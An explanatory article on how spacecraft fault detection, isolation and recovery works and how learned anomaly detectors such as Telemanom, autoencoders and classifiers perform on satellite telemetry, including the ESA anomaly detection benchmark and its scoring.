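# Machine learning for spacecraft fault handling and autonomous landing: how it works and how far it has been verified

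## How does a spacecraft handle faults, and what would a learned model change?

Spacecraft fault handling means detecting a failure on board, locating the failed part and restoring a safe or working state. Engineers call it fault detection, isolation and recovery, or FDIR. It uses telemetry, the measurements and status values that a spacecraft records about itself. Each series of values is called a channel. FDIR in service today is mostly conventional software that follows rules engineers wrote and tested before launch.

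Researchers are developing learned models for fault handling and for landing, where the software has to find a spot free of rocks and slopes and steer to it in the last minutes of descent. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data or simulated experience rather than from hand-written rules.

Spacecraft differ in how much they handle failures on their own. The operability standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2008), which writes engineering standards for European missions, defines two levels of this autonomy. At level F1, the spacecraft reports the anomaly, cuts off the failed equipment and enters a safe state. At level F2, it also reconfigures itself and resumes the mission. An anomaly here is any unusual and unwanted behaviour in telemetry, whether or not a fault caused it.

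### A reaction wheel begins to stick

A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel. When the motor speeds it up, the spacecraft turns the other way, so a set of wheels can point a telescope without burning fuel. But wheels wear out. On XMM-Newton, a European Space Agency (ESA) X-ray telescope, one wheel began to need more torque and current than expected while the telescope was pointing steadily. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) attributes this to increased friction, possibly from a lack of lubricant.

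Suppose a wheel like that one sticks on a European satellite with conventional FDIR. The satellite's software follows the Packet Utilization Standard (ECSS, 2016), which defines numbered on-board services. Service 12, on-board monitoring, samples the wheel's motor current at a fixed interval and compares it with a low and a high limit. It can also check that a status value equals an expected value and, as an option, that the change between consecutive readings stays within a band. Engineers can add a condition so that the check runs only while the wheel is on.

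Each check has a "repetition number", the count of consecutive readings that must agree before the channel's status changes. As an invented example, the software might sample a current once a second, with a limit of 1 ampere and a repetition number of 5. A single corrupted reading of 3 amperes has no effect, and neither do four high readings followed by a normal one. Five high readings in a row change the status to "above high limit" and raise an event. This confirmation time keeps glitches from setting off recoveries but adds a few seconds' delay. Service 12 can also combine checks, so that an event follows only when, for example, the current is too high and the wheel speed is too low at the same time.

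Service 5, event reporting, then gives the event an identifier and reports it to the ground. Service 19, event-action, matches the identifier to the response that engineers paired with it. The response is usually a stored sequence of commands, which service 18 (on-board control procedures) or service 21 (request sequencing) carries out. In this example, the commands switch off the sticking wheel, switch on the spare and resume pointing. A major advantage of this chain is that a reviewer can read every step. *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation for Real-Time Multivariate Time Series Fault* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the operational state of the art.

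If the spare does not fix the problem, the next level up handles the fault. Gallon and colleagues describe five levels, from the single unit through the subsystem to the whole system, and each acts only when the level below cannot resolve or isolate the fault. In its operability standard, ECSS asks designers to deal with failures at the lowest level possible and warns against excessive caution, such as putting the entire spacecraft into safe mode because of trouble in one instrument. Ground controllers are the highest level and must be able to override any autonomous function on board.

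### Safe mode, and the landing that has none

Safe mode is a minimal state in which a spacecraft maintains its power, temperature and communication and waits for instructions. NASA's planet-hunting telescope Kepler entered it twice in May 2013, first on the evening of 1 May. Engineers found out at a scheduled contact on 3 May and returned the telescope to work late on 6 May, according to SpaceRef's *Kepler Enters and Exits Safe Mode* (2013). Reaction wheel 4 then failed on 11 May, according to Cowing's *Kepler Mission Manager Update* (2013). Engineers learned of the failure about three days later, at the contact on 14 May. The spacecraft was in safe mode again, spinning slowly with its solar panels toward the Sun (SpaceRef, *NASA Kepler Mission Manager Update 15 May 2013*, 2013).

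The automatic response had also switched off some redundant electronics, in case they had caused the pointing error. Engineers found that they had not and turned them back on. This was a false positive from a conventional system, and it did little harm because engineers could reverse the action and had time to do so. On 15 May the team moved Kepler into a state that used very little fuel, and Cowing reports that they expected to spend weeks or possibly months on analysis, testing each planned command on a test bed first.

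Similarly, the Swift space telescope entered safe mode on 18 January 2022 because a reaction wheel failed, according to the mission's news log (NASA, *2022*, 2022). It resumed pointed observations a month later, on 17 February, with its five remaining wheels (Cenko, *Swift resumes pointed science observations*, 2022).

Safe mode has drawbacks. Kepler's safe mode relied on thrusters, so a long wait could use up the propellant needed for a recovery. Its operators had designed the fuel-saving state for that reason. Still, in orbit, safe mode usually gives engineers time to work on a problem that would otherwise be an emergency.

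A lander in its last seconds has no such state to enter. If it cuts its engines it falls, and if it hovers it runs out of fuel. The time needed to confirm a fault hardly mattered for the wheel, but a lander descending at 20 metres per second drops 100 metres in five seconds. NASA's *HR-37*, a fault-recovery requirement for human-rated spacecraft, states that software cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time. One of its examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 after a failure in the descent system. Nothing on board detected the failure, and the lander could not recover from it.

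Some operations in orbit are similar. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) singles out missions in which one spacecraft approaches another, because their FDIR must also detect and avoid collisions. A spacecraft that shuts down and waits a few metres from its target may drift into it.

### What fixed limits miss

The sticking wheel in the example above drew enough current to cross a limit, but a real wheel can develop a problem without crossing one. Friction in a wheel on ESA's Venus Express began to climb around the end of March 2010, and the readings reached the alarm limit but didn't cross it. Martínez Heras and Donati report that engineers caught the rise only because they were already watching the wheels closely.

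In the second case, a thermostat on XMM-Newton began to malfunction in mid-May 2009. The range of temperatures over which it switched kept narrowing, so for a time its readings were further inside the limits than a healthy thermostat's. A first drop to almost 22 degrees raised no alarm. The temperature did not trip the limit until 13 July, when it reached 21.25 degrees, two months after the trouble began.

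Tighter limits would have caught both earlier, but operators already receive alarms they expect and ignore. For example, one radio channel goes out of limits at the beginning and end of every ground-station pass. Limits also need adjusting as a spacecraft ages, and they protect only the channels that someone has set them for.

A stuck sensor is even harder to detect. If an accelerometer sticks at a normal reading, the value can stay within limits indefinitely. Checking the change between readings may not help, because the change is also zero when the spacecraft is not manoeuvring. Gallon and colleagues point out that conventional FDIR usually detects such a fault only when it drives another channel out of range, and that the fault develops unchecked until then.

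People currently fill these gaps. Pesola et al. describe spacecraft fault management as traditionally a largely manual process, in which operators study telemetry from the spacecraft. Distance slows this process, since a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, and the reply takes just as long. There is also too much for people to check. XMM-Newton alone has some 2,000 channels worth checking every day, and an operator with hundreds or thousands of satellites cannot give each one its own team. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, notes that large constellations such as Starlink increasingly rely on automated collision avoidance. Collision avoidance is a different task from diagnosing faults, but the same shortage of human attention affects both.

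### From hand-built models to learned ones

Engineers have long wanted a better method than checking readings against limits. Earlier on-board diagnosis mostly used hand-built models of how components affect one another, which software used to work out which failure would explain the readings. ESA's *Fault detection, isolation and recovery* describes one toolkit for this, AFDIR, which offered causal networks and Bayesian networks (maps of the probabilities that link faults to symptoms). People can inspect these models, but building them takes a great deal of expert work, and they cover only the interactions that the experts thought of.

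ESA's SMART-FDIR project studied what artificial intelligence could add to FDIR. It ran from June 2002 to June 2003 under the Italian company Alenia Spazio, with the Politecnico di Milano as subcontractor. The team built a prototype and assessed it against the conventional FDIR of GOCE, a satellite for measuring Earth's gravity field. To detect faults, they derived a model of normal behaviour from time series, because the subsystems interacted too closely for anyone to write equations for the whole satellite. To identify the fault and choose a recovery, they used logical models of the satellite and assigned a penalty to each permitted change of state so that the software could pick the best recovery. They concluded that AI deserved consideration for on-board FDIR, and that the space sector lacked guidelines for developing it. They based these conclusions on a prototype and one reference satellite,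 without a flight test. In 2024, Rosa and colleagues still listed AI-based FDIR as an open topic, and ESA's working group had too little information about it to include it in the new FDIR handbook.

Much of the current work uses neural networks, which are large formulas arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For the sticking wheel, the input might be the last hundred readings of current, speed and temperature, and the output a single score for how likely a fault is.

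Training sets the network's weights. A program runs examples through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the output is from what the engineers want, changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The ECSS (2024) handbook on machine learning for space defines inference as giving the model an input and computing its output. A spacecraft can carry a trained model with frozen weights and use it only for inference.

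In supervised learning, every training example has a label, such as "healthy wheel" or "sticking wheel". This works well for faults that have happened before, but Martínez Heras and Donati argue that the anomalies that hurt operations most are generally happening for the first time, so no labels exist for them. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data. It assumes that anomalies are rare, so it may treat a fault that has recurred often enough as normal behaviour. Martínez Heras and Donati chose a compromise, semi-supervised learning, in which engineers supply only examples of normal behaviour. The software flags whatever differs from those examples, so flagged behaviour is new but not necessarily a fault.

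In reinforcement learning, a controller instead tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward. For a lander, the reward might favour a soft touchdown and penalise fuel use. The controller learns from this reward rather than from examples of correct landings, so any error in the simulator or the reward can affect its behaviour.

### Showing that it works

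Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, by test, analysis or proof. Validation means showing that the system suits its intended use, which includes asking whether the requirements were the right ones. A wheel monitor may meet a requirement to flag any current above 1 ampere within five seconds and still be useless if wheels of that type fail at lower currents. Assurance is the argument and evidence, including the results of verification and validation, that a system is safe enough for its use. In machine learning, "validation data" has a different meaning. It refers to the data that developers use to tune settings such as the number of layers, and good results on them do not show that the system suits its intended use.

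With conventional FDIR, an engineer can trace a requirement to a particular limit or line of code. In a neural network, the equivalent behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of weights, none of which means anything alone. The ECSS machine-learning handbook states that developers cannot verify and validate machine learning for critical applications against the standard requirements, because those requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not learning systems. This distinction is a little loose, since a network with frozen weights is normally deterministic too. The main difficulty is that reviewers have no written rule to check, and tests cover only the inputs that testers thought to include.

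### Three degrees of authority

How much of this matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model has the least authority when it only advises operators. The XMM-Newton team uses one that lists the channels showing new behaviour each day, and engineers decide what the list means. A false alarm wastes some of their time, and a missed fault leaves them no worse off than they would be without the model, as long as they still check the channels themselves.

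A model with more authority triggers a stored recovery. Gallon and colleagues trained a network to recognise frozen motion sensors on a simulated, drone-like asteroid explorer, and connected it to the ordinary chain of services, which then carries out the recovery. The network replaces the limit check, but the response is still the one engineers wrote. With this authority, a false alarm can take a healthy sensor out of use or interrupt the mission, though reviewers can check what each stored response would do at the worst possible moment.

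A model with the highest degree of authority commands the spacecraft. Its output sets the thrust of a lander's engines or selects the landing site that conventional guidance then flies to. Models from the second degree upward all count as learned controllers, because their output changes what the spacecraft does, but this is the only degree at which engineers have no list of pre-written actions to review. Landing requires this degree of authority, and it is the one phase of flight without a safe mode. Engineers must therefore either rule out dangerous commands beforehand or add a simpler onboard mechanism that overrides them within seconds, an approach called run-time assurance.

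## How does a learned model recognise a fault in telemetry?

A learned detector turns recent telemetry into an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A conventional limit check does much the same, with the raw reading as its score. But a learned score can also depend on what the spacecraft was doing at the time, so the detector can flag a temperature that is well within its limits but abnormal for that activity. Developers derive the score from forecast error, reconstruction error, the rarity of a reading, or the output of a classifier trained on known faults.

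### Forecasting the next reading

Telemanom, a program from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, set the pattern for later forecasting detectors. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, trained a separate neural network for each channel they studied on two spacecraft, the SMAP Earth-observation satellite and the Mars rover Curiosity. They used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a running summary of the earlier steps. Each network takes the last 250 steps of its channel, along with coded information about commands, and forecasts the next value. The score starts from a simple difference:

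error = |actual reading − forecast|

Training needs no fault labels, only a stretch of mostly normal telemetry. In these experiments, about two days was usually enough.

Suppose a network forecasts a battery's temperature. On healthy data its errors average 0.10 °C, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.05 °C. Engineers set the threshold at the mean plus four standard deviations, 0.10 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.30 °C. If the network then forecasts 22.5 °C and the sensor reads 22.9 °C, the error is 0.40 °C and the detector flags the reading. A fixed limit of 40 °C would not trip until the battery had warmed by about another 17 °C.

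Telemanom smooths the errors before it applies the threshold, using a running average that gives more weight to recent ones. It does this because forecasts often miss the exact moment of an abrupt but normal change, which makes the error jump briefly. If each new error had a weight of 0.2, an error of 0.40 °C would have to last for five readings to raise the smoothed value from 0.10 °C to above 0.30 °C. The smoothing works like the repetition number in a conventional check and delays detection in the same way.

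Forecasting is good at finding values that are ordinary in themselves but unusual for the time they occur. Of the 105 anomalies that Hundman and colleagues took from incident reports, 43 were of this kind, and Telemanom found 69% of them. It found 90% of the others, which a well-set limit would probably have caught too.

A detector that relies on forecasts is weaker against slow faults. Each forecast starts from the latest readings, so if a temperature rises by a hundredth of a degree per reading, the forecast rises too and the error stays small. A sensor stuck at a normal value can also go undetected, because a flat line is easy to forecast. The detector can catch this fault only if the network forecasts a change, for instance when the satellite moves into sunlight.

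### Where to put the threshold

If the engineers in the battery example lower the threshold to two standard deviations above the mean, or 0.20 °C, the detector will catch smaller faults. If they raise it to seven, or 0.45 °C, it will miss the 22.9 °C reading.

A low threshold causes more false alarms. If the errors followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the error on a healthy reading would exceed two standard deviations about once in 44 readings, and four about once in 32,000. SMAP's pilot system processed over a million values a day from more than 700 channels. At that volume, a threshold of two standard deviations would produce about 23,000 false alarms a day, and a threshold of four would produce about 32. These figures are only rough guides, because Hundman and colleagues tested all their sets of smoothed errors and found that none followed a normal distribution.

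They also measured the trade-off on real anomalies, using a different thresholding method, one that assumes a bell curve. When it flagged errors with less than a 1 in 100 chance of occurring normally, it missed 30 anomalies and raised 24 false alarms, as calculated from their percentages. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, misses rose to 35 and false alarms fell to 10.

Telemanom avoids the bell-curve assumption by choosing a threshold from the errors themselves. It tries a range of values, from 2.5 to 10 standard deviations above the mean in these experiments, and keeps the one that maximises

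(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (number of flagged errors + number of flagged stretches²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the smoothed errors, and Δμ and Δσ are the decreases in each when the program removes the errors above the threshold. A good threshold therefore removes a few errors that account for much of the spread.

A second step, called pruning, ranks the flagged stretches from largest to smallest by their highest error. It then relabels as normal every stretch below the last drop of more than 13% between one stretch and the next. Pruning cut false alarms from 93 to 12 and raised misses from 16 to 21, which seems worthwhile. Daily use would produce more false alarms, because the experiment covered only about five days around each known anomaly and left out channels where nothing had happened.

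### Reconstructing a whole window

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, use one for an ESA mission. It takes a window of 64 time steps across all the input channels, compresses it into 16 numbers and rebuilds the window from them. The score is the mean squared error:

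s = (1 / LF) × Σ (x − x̂)²

L is the number of time steps, F the number of channels, x a reading and x̂ its reconstruction, and the sum covers every reading in the window. Sixteen numbers can capture the patterns that recur in training but little else, so the model reconstructs an unfamiliar window poorly. Like forecasting, the method needs normal telemetry but no labels. It suits faults that break a relation between channels, such as when a wheel's motor current rises but its speed does not.

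Averaging over the window can hide a short fault. With ten channels, a window holds 640 readings. If one is off by 5 units and the rest are perfect, the score is 25/640, or about 0.04. An error of 0.2 on every reading would give about the same score. Stuck sensors are again hard to detect, because a flat line is easy to reconstruct.

Scores also shift as a spacecraft ages or changes its routine, so a fixed threshold becomes unreliable. Alcarria and colleagues recompute the threshold every month using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events. They take u, the 98th percentile of the month's training scores, fit a curve to the scores above it, and calculate the level that only 1% of scores should exceed. If the amounts by which scores exceed u follow an exponential distribution with scale σ, that level is u + σ ln(0.02/0.01), or about u + 0.69σ. They let the threshold change by at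 most 5% a month to limit the effect of one unusual month. A slowly worsening fault could still raise it by as much as 80% in a year.

### Scoring how rare a reading is

Statistical outlier methods skip the forecast and ask how unusual a reading is compared with the training data. An isolation forest does this with random cuts. It picks a channel and a value at random, splits the data there, and repeats until each reading is alone. An extreme reading usually ends up alone after a few cuts, while one in a dense cluster takes many. The forest repeats this over many random trees and computes

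s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the reading and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. A typical reading scores about 0.5. For trees built on 256 readings, c is about 10.2, so a reading that takes three cuts on average scores 0.82.

Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, tested two other methods. The first, ECOD, finds for each channel the share p of training readings that are at least as extreme in the same direction, then adds up the channels:

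score = −Σ log p

With natural logarithms, a reading in the middle of its range adds 0.7, and one that only a thousandth of readings exceed adds 6.9. The second, the elliptic envelope, fits one ellipsoidal cloud to the data and measures the distance from its centre:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In this formula, μ is the mean reading and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the channels vary together. For a single channel, d is the number of standard deviations between the reading and the mean.

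These methods need no labels and relatively little computing, but they ignore the order of readings. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, note that such outlier methods assume independent samples. Shuffling a day of telemetry would leave every score unchanged, so a temperature typical of daytime looks normal even at night. Developers can partly fix this by scoring short windows instead of single readings.

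ECOD also scores each channel separately, so it misses unusual combinations of values that are each normal on their own. The elliptic envelope can catch such combinations, but it assumes that normal data form a single cloud. If a satellite has two operating modes, the centre of the fitted cloud may fall between them, at a state the satellite is never in.

Nguyen and colleagues set their threshold at the 99.9th percentile of scores on held-back data. At one reading every ten seconds, this would produce about nine flags a day even if new telemetry behaved just like the held-back data.

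### Why a planned manoeuvre sets off an alarm

A high score from any of these methods means only that the telemetry differs from the training data. When a satellite makes its first large manoeuvre, its wheel speeds, currents and temperatures may all change in ways that are absent from that data, and the alarm correctly flags the new behaviour even if there is no fault. Kotowski and colleagues call such planned or expected changes rare nominal events. Their clearest example is a reset, which is nominal if the ground commanded it and an anomaly otherwise, although the telemetry may look the same in both cases.

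The obvious remedy is to give the model the commands as well as the telemetry. Telemanom does this only in crude form. Its input records which module a command went to and whether the command was sent or received, but not its purpose. Kotowski and colleagues checked 20 candidate algorithms against the needs of spacecraft operators, and none could explicitly learn to recognise rare nominal events. A detector that triggers recoveries on its own might therefore mistake a planned manoeuvre for a fault and abort it.

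Retraining on recent data helps a model adapt to new routines, but it can also make the model miss a slowly developing fault. The SMAP pilot retrained its networks every three days. The failing XMM-Newton thermostat took two months to reach its limit, and a model retrained that often might have learned each slightly narrower temperature range as normal.

### Training on known faults

A classifier takes a window of telemetry and assigns it to a category. It needs labelled examples of every category, and because real faults are scarce, developers often simulate them. A team at the Politecnico di Milano, in *Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems* (2025), simulated a small satellite and inserted six kinds of fault into its signals: a sudden offset, a drift, erratic noise, spikes, a stuck value and lost data. They cut the signals into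 20-second windows and reduced each to 26 features, such as its mean, spread and frequency content. A network turned these into one raw score z per category, and a function called softmax converted the scores to probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

A classifier trained on suitably labelled data can learn to detect faults that simpler checks miss. One team's conventional detector monitored changes in a signal's variance and could barely detect slow drifts. A network trained specifically on drifts flagged one within seconds in a simulated run.

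The weakness comes from the softmax formula, which makes the probabilities add up to one across the known categories and leaves none for "none of these". Suppose a network has only the categories "healthy", "drift" and "stuck", and a sensor begins to oscillate. If the raw scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives 66%, 24% and 10%, and the network classifies the fault as healthy. Adding an "unknown" category doesn't solve this by itself, because the developers would still need examples to train it on.

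A classifier can misdiagnose even a known fault if the fault appears in an unfamiliar way. In one of the Milan simulations, a magnetometer became erratic, and the network diagnosed spikes for about two seconds before classifying the fault correctly. Its training data had contained no faults that began so near the end of a window. However, networks trained on single faults often did better on signals that could contain two, without retraining. Classifiers can therefore generalise to some extent, though two familiar faults at once are an easier test than a new fault.

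A learned model can rely on a narrow cue. *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2024) compared a neural network with a decision tree, a model whose rules an engineer can read, on the frozen motion sensors from the Airbus asteroid-explorer project. The tree flagged a fault mainly when the rate of change dropped to zero. On accelerometer data it found 68% of the faulty samples, and all those it missed had noise on top of the stuck value, which kept the rate of change away from zero. The network found 96%, but it also struggled with noise, and engineers could not read its rules. Gallon and colleagues add that even a slight shift in the incoming data may make retraining necessary.

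The length of the window also limits what a model can detect. Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on windows of 15 to 100 steps at 30-second intervals, or 7.5 to 50 minutes. A trend that takes days to show is barely visible in a window that short.

### Running the detector on board

Software on the ground can wait for a full batch of telemetry. Telemanom processed 70 minutes of data at a time to match SMAP's downlinks. A detector that triggers recoveries has to be causal, meaning it uses only data that have already arrived. The same rule applies to scaling the readings and setting the threshold. If developers use a whole mission's data for either step, their tests include information from the future.

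Irregular sampling makes causality harder to maintain. Most models need evenly spaced inputs, but a channel might report at 8:10:14 and then not until 8:10:38. Linear interpolation at 8:10:30 would need the 8:10:38 reading, which hasn't arrived yet. Kotowski and colleagues instead use zero-order hold, which repeats the last known value until a new one arrives. This also avoids impossible values, such as a switch that is half on. The drawback is that a repeated value looks the same to the model as a fresh reading, and a long gap looks like a stuck sensor.

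Memory and processor time are also limited. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) targeted a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, with a 200 MHz processor and 16 MB of working memory (RAM). They shrank a forecaster, a classifier and a network that classifies telemetry converted into images. For each, they trained more than 50 versions with different numbers of layers, filter sizes and activation functions. They discarded any version if another was better in accuracy or computing requirements and no worse in the other, then picked one that balanced the two.

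| Detector | RAM before | RAM after | Share of CubeSat RAM | Multiplications per run, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 2,043 KB | 59 KB | 0.36% | 56.7 million, 0.35 million |
| Classifier | 1,606 KB | 122 KB | 0.74% | 56.5 million, 0.91 million |
| Image classifier | 8,193 KB | 1,024 KB | 6.25% | 959 million, 45 million |

All three shrunken models missed more anomalies than the originals. The memory figures are estimates from a profiling tool, and Goetze and colleagues did not measure running time or energy use on flight hardware. If the processor completed one multiplication per clock cycle, which is optimistic, the small forecaster would take about 2 milliseconds per run and the image classifier about a quarter of a second.

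The forecaster's 59 KB also excludes its thresholding step, which works on batches and requires extra computation. The classifier needs no such step, so it is easier to run in real time. If each of 700 channels needed its own small forecaster, as in the SMAP pilot, the forecasters would take up 166 KB each and would not fit in the CubeSat's 64 MB of flash memory.

Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. Alcarria and colleagues' autoencoder needed an average of 7.7 GB of memory and 17 minutes for each monthly update on an ordinary processor, so a CubeSat with 16 MB would have to receive its new weights from the ground.

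## How well do learned detectors work on real telemetry?

The best learned detectors find most real anomalies on a few well-chosen channels and raise very few false alarms there. But most detectors researchers have tried on a satellite's full set of monitored channels have raised far too many false alarms. Some newer detectors have much higher published scores, but their developers tested them in different ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real.

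### The ESA benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from the ESA Anomaly Detection Benchmark (ESA-ADB), which Kotowski and colleagues released in 2024. It contains more than 700 million telemetry data points from each of two ESA satellites. To protect operational details, the team called the satellites Mission 1 and Mission 2, renamed the channels and rescaled the readings. They also stretched each timeline by an undisclosed factor, so the stated durations of 14 years and 3.5 years are longer than the real ones.

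Detectors have to monitor 58 of Mission 1's 76 channels and 47 of Mission 2's 100. The other channels, such as counters and status flags, serve only as extra input.

ESA's operations engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled the events by hand, channel by channel. They marked 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events (unusual but planned) in Mission 1, and 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events in Mission 2. Mission 2 therefore has about 20 rare nominal events for every anomaly. The team left a third satellite out of the benchmark because it had only eight anomalies, all easy to find, and almost 400 communication gaps.

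Developers train on the first half of each mission and test on the second, so no information from the future reaches the model. The benchmark also has a small set of channels for each mission, six for Mission 1 and 11 for Mission 2, meant for first experiments and possible on-board use. Kotowski and colleagues chose channels that engineers care about and that depend little on the rest of the spacecraft.

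### Scoring alarms against events

The main score works on events, not individual readings. An alarm is correct if it overlaps any part of a labelled event, and each event counts once, whether it lasts a minute or a week. The score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of events found:

corrected precision P = correct alarms / all alarms × true-negative rate

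recall R = events found / all events

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The true-negative rate is the share of nominal time during which the detector raises no alarm. Without this rate in the score, a detector could get a perfect result by raising one unbroken alarm for the whole test, because that alarm would overlap every event and leave no separate false alarms to count. With the rate included, that detector scores zero because its true-negative rate is zero.

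Suppose a detector raises 10 alarms, of which eight are correct, and finds eight of 16 events. It stays silent for 90% of the nominal time. Its corrected precision is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and its recall is 0.5, so

F0.5 = 1.25 × 0.72 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 0.72 + 0.5) = 0.66

Without the correction, precision would be 0.8 and the score 0.71.

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. If the detector in this example had a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.72, its score would fall to 0.53. Kotowski and colleagues chose this weighting with ESA's operations engineers because false alarms take time to resolve and discourage operators from using the system. That makes sense for a tool that advises people. If a detector triggers recoveries by itself, a missed fault may do more harm, and engineers might reasonably choose another weighting.

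The main scores also treat rare nominal events as events to find, just like anomalies, because the detectors cannot explicitly recognise them. A detector therefore gains credit for flagging a planned manoeuvre and loses credit for missing one. To address this, the benchmark includes separate scores for anomalies alone, which ignore alarms on rare nominal events.

### The 2024 baselines

Kotowski and colleagues tested eight types of detector, mostly with default settings, to give later researchers a starting point. The table shows five of the versions they tested. Each cell gives the F0.5 score for all events, then for anomalies alone.

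| Detector | Mission 1, 6 channels | Mission 1, all channels | Mission 2, 11 channels | Mission 2, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom with pruning | 0.786 / 0.968 | 0.061 / 0.039 | 0.842 / 0.000 | 0.071 / 0.001 |
| Telemanom without pruning | 0.178 / 0.090 | 0.008 / 0.005 | 0.224 / 0.001 | 0.064 / 0.001 |
| Autoencoder | 0.075 / 0.026 | 0.007 / 0.004 | 0.079 / <0.001 | 0.011 / <0.001 |
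| Isolation forest on windows | <0.001 / <0.001 | ran out of memory | 0.949 / 0.000 | 0.042 / <0.001 |
| Fixed limit of five standard deviations | 0.253 / 0.211 | 0.003 / 0.002 | 0.075 / <0.001 | 0.241 / 0.001 |

On Mission 1's six channels, pruned Telemanom had a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424 across all events. The test half contains 29 anomalies and 36 rare nominal events in these channels. The recall figures imply that Telemanom found 25 of the anomalies but flagged only about three of the rare nominal events, which are planned changes that operators would not want it to flag. Its recall was lower for all events than for anomalies alone because it did not flag most of these planned changes.

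The model had not learned to recognise those changes, though. The small channel sets include no commands, so it had no information about what ground controllers had planned. More likely, its forecast errors during most of these events were too small to pass the pruning step. The team set the pruning threshold by hand after looking at errors in the training data, a choice they describe as highly subjective. Without pruning, recall rose to 0.894 and precision fell to 0.148.

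Five outlier methods, including the isolation forest, scored below 0.001 on the same six channels. Noise and changes in the sampling rate caused huge numbers of false alarms.

Detectors performed much worse with more channels. The best score on all of Mission 1's channels was 0.061. This was partly because the full set contains other events, so Kotowski and colleagues also trained pruned Telemanom on every channel and scored it only on the original six. Its score dropped from 0.786 to 0.054. Each extra channel is another chance for a false alarm, and a real spacecraft may have thousands of channels. Because the channels are closely linked, false alarms also often spread to channels that have nothing to do with the event.

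The isolation forest's F0.5 score of 0.949 on Mission 2 is the highest in the table for all events and perhaps the most misleading. The 11 channels contain mainly rare nominal events with large, sudden changes, which an isolation forest finds easily, but it found none of the real anomalies. It also raised between four and five alarms for each event it detected, and these count as a single success in the F0.5 score.

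No detector reliably picked out Mission 2's anomalies. On the full channel set, Telemanom found all of them, but its corrected precision was about 0.001. The fixed limit, which uses no neural network and flags any reading more than five standard deviations from the channel's mean, had the highest score for all events on that set. These results rest on very few cases, since the second half of Mission 2 contains nine anomalies in the full set and four in the small one.

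The F0.5 score also leaves out timing, which the benchmark measures separately and ranks low among operators' priorities. About 86% of pruned Telemanom's correct alarms on Mission 1's six channels began before the labelled start of the event. Operators told the team they may treat such an alarm as false if they cannot confirm a problem soon afterwards. An early alarm from an onboard detector could trigger a recovery while the equipment still appears healthy.

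### Did later detectors do better?

ESA followed the benchmark with a public competition on Mission 1 data, held on the data-science website Kaggle. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes one of the most successful entries. The entry trains decision-tree classifiers on each channel, using simple statistics and each window's similarity to short patterns cut from known anomalies. A second stage combines the classifiers for each channel, and a third combines the channels.

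The organisers used 35% of a hidden test set for a public leaderboard during the competition and kept the other 65% private until the end. The entry came first on the public leaderboard with 0.931 and third on the private one with 0.853.

Some of that drop probably comes from choosing a model by its public score. Allegrini and Pompei report results for 21 versions of their method. The version that combined windows of three lengths scored 92.9% on the public data and 85.3% on the private data, while a version with only the two shorter lengths scored 85.6% and 90.0%. Choosing between these two by public score would have meant picking the one that did worse on the larger, private test. Private scores for all 21 versions ranged from 24.3% to 90.0%, so small design choices mattered a great deal.

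The competition used ESA-ADB's score, but a score of 0.853 is easier to compare with other entries than with the 2024 baselines, which Kotowski and colleagues did not run on the hidden test set. The competition also counted rare nominal events as events to flag, so a high score is no evidence that an entry can tell a fault from a planned reset.

In their March 2026 edge-device study, Goetze and colleagues report that their full-size forecaster scored 92.7% on Mission 1's six channels, with 99.8% precision and 72.3% recall. The score fell to 88.8% after they shrank the model to fit a CubeSat. A classifier's score fell from 72.4% to 48.5% after shrinking, and the smaller version found only 16.9% of events.

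The forecaster's recall of 72.3% corresponds to 47 of the 65 events in the test half, but only 29 of those 65 are anomalies. If the team used the benchmark's standard labels, at least 18 of the 47 detected events were rare nominal events. So although the forecaster scores higher than pruned Telemanom's 0.786, an operator who wants alarms only for real anomalies might well prefer the 2024 detector.

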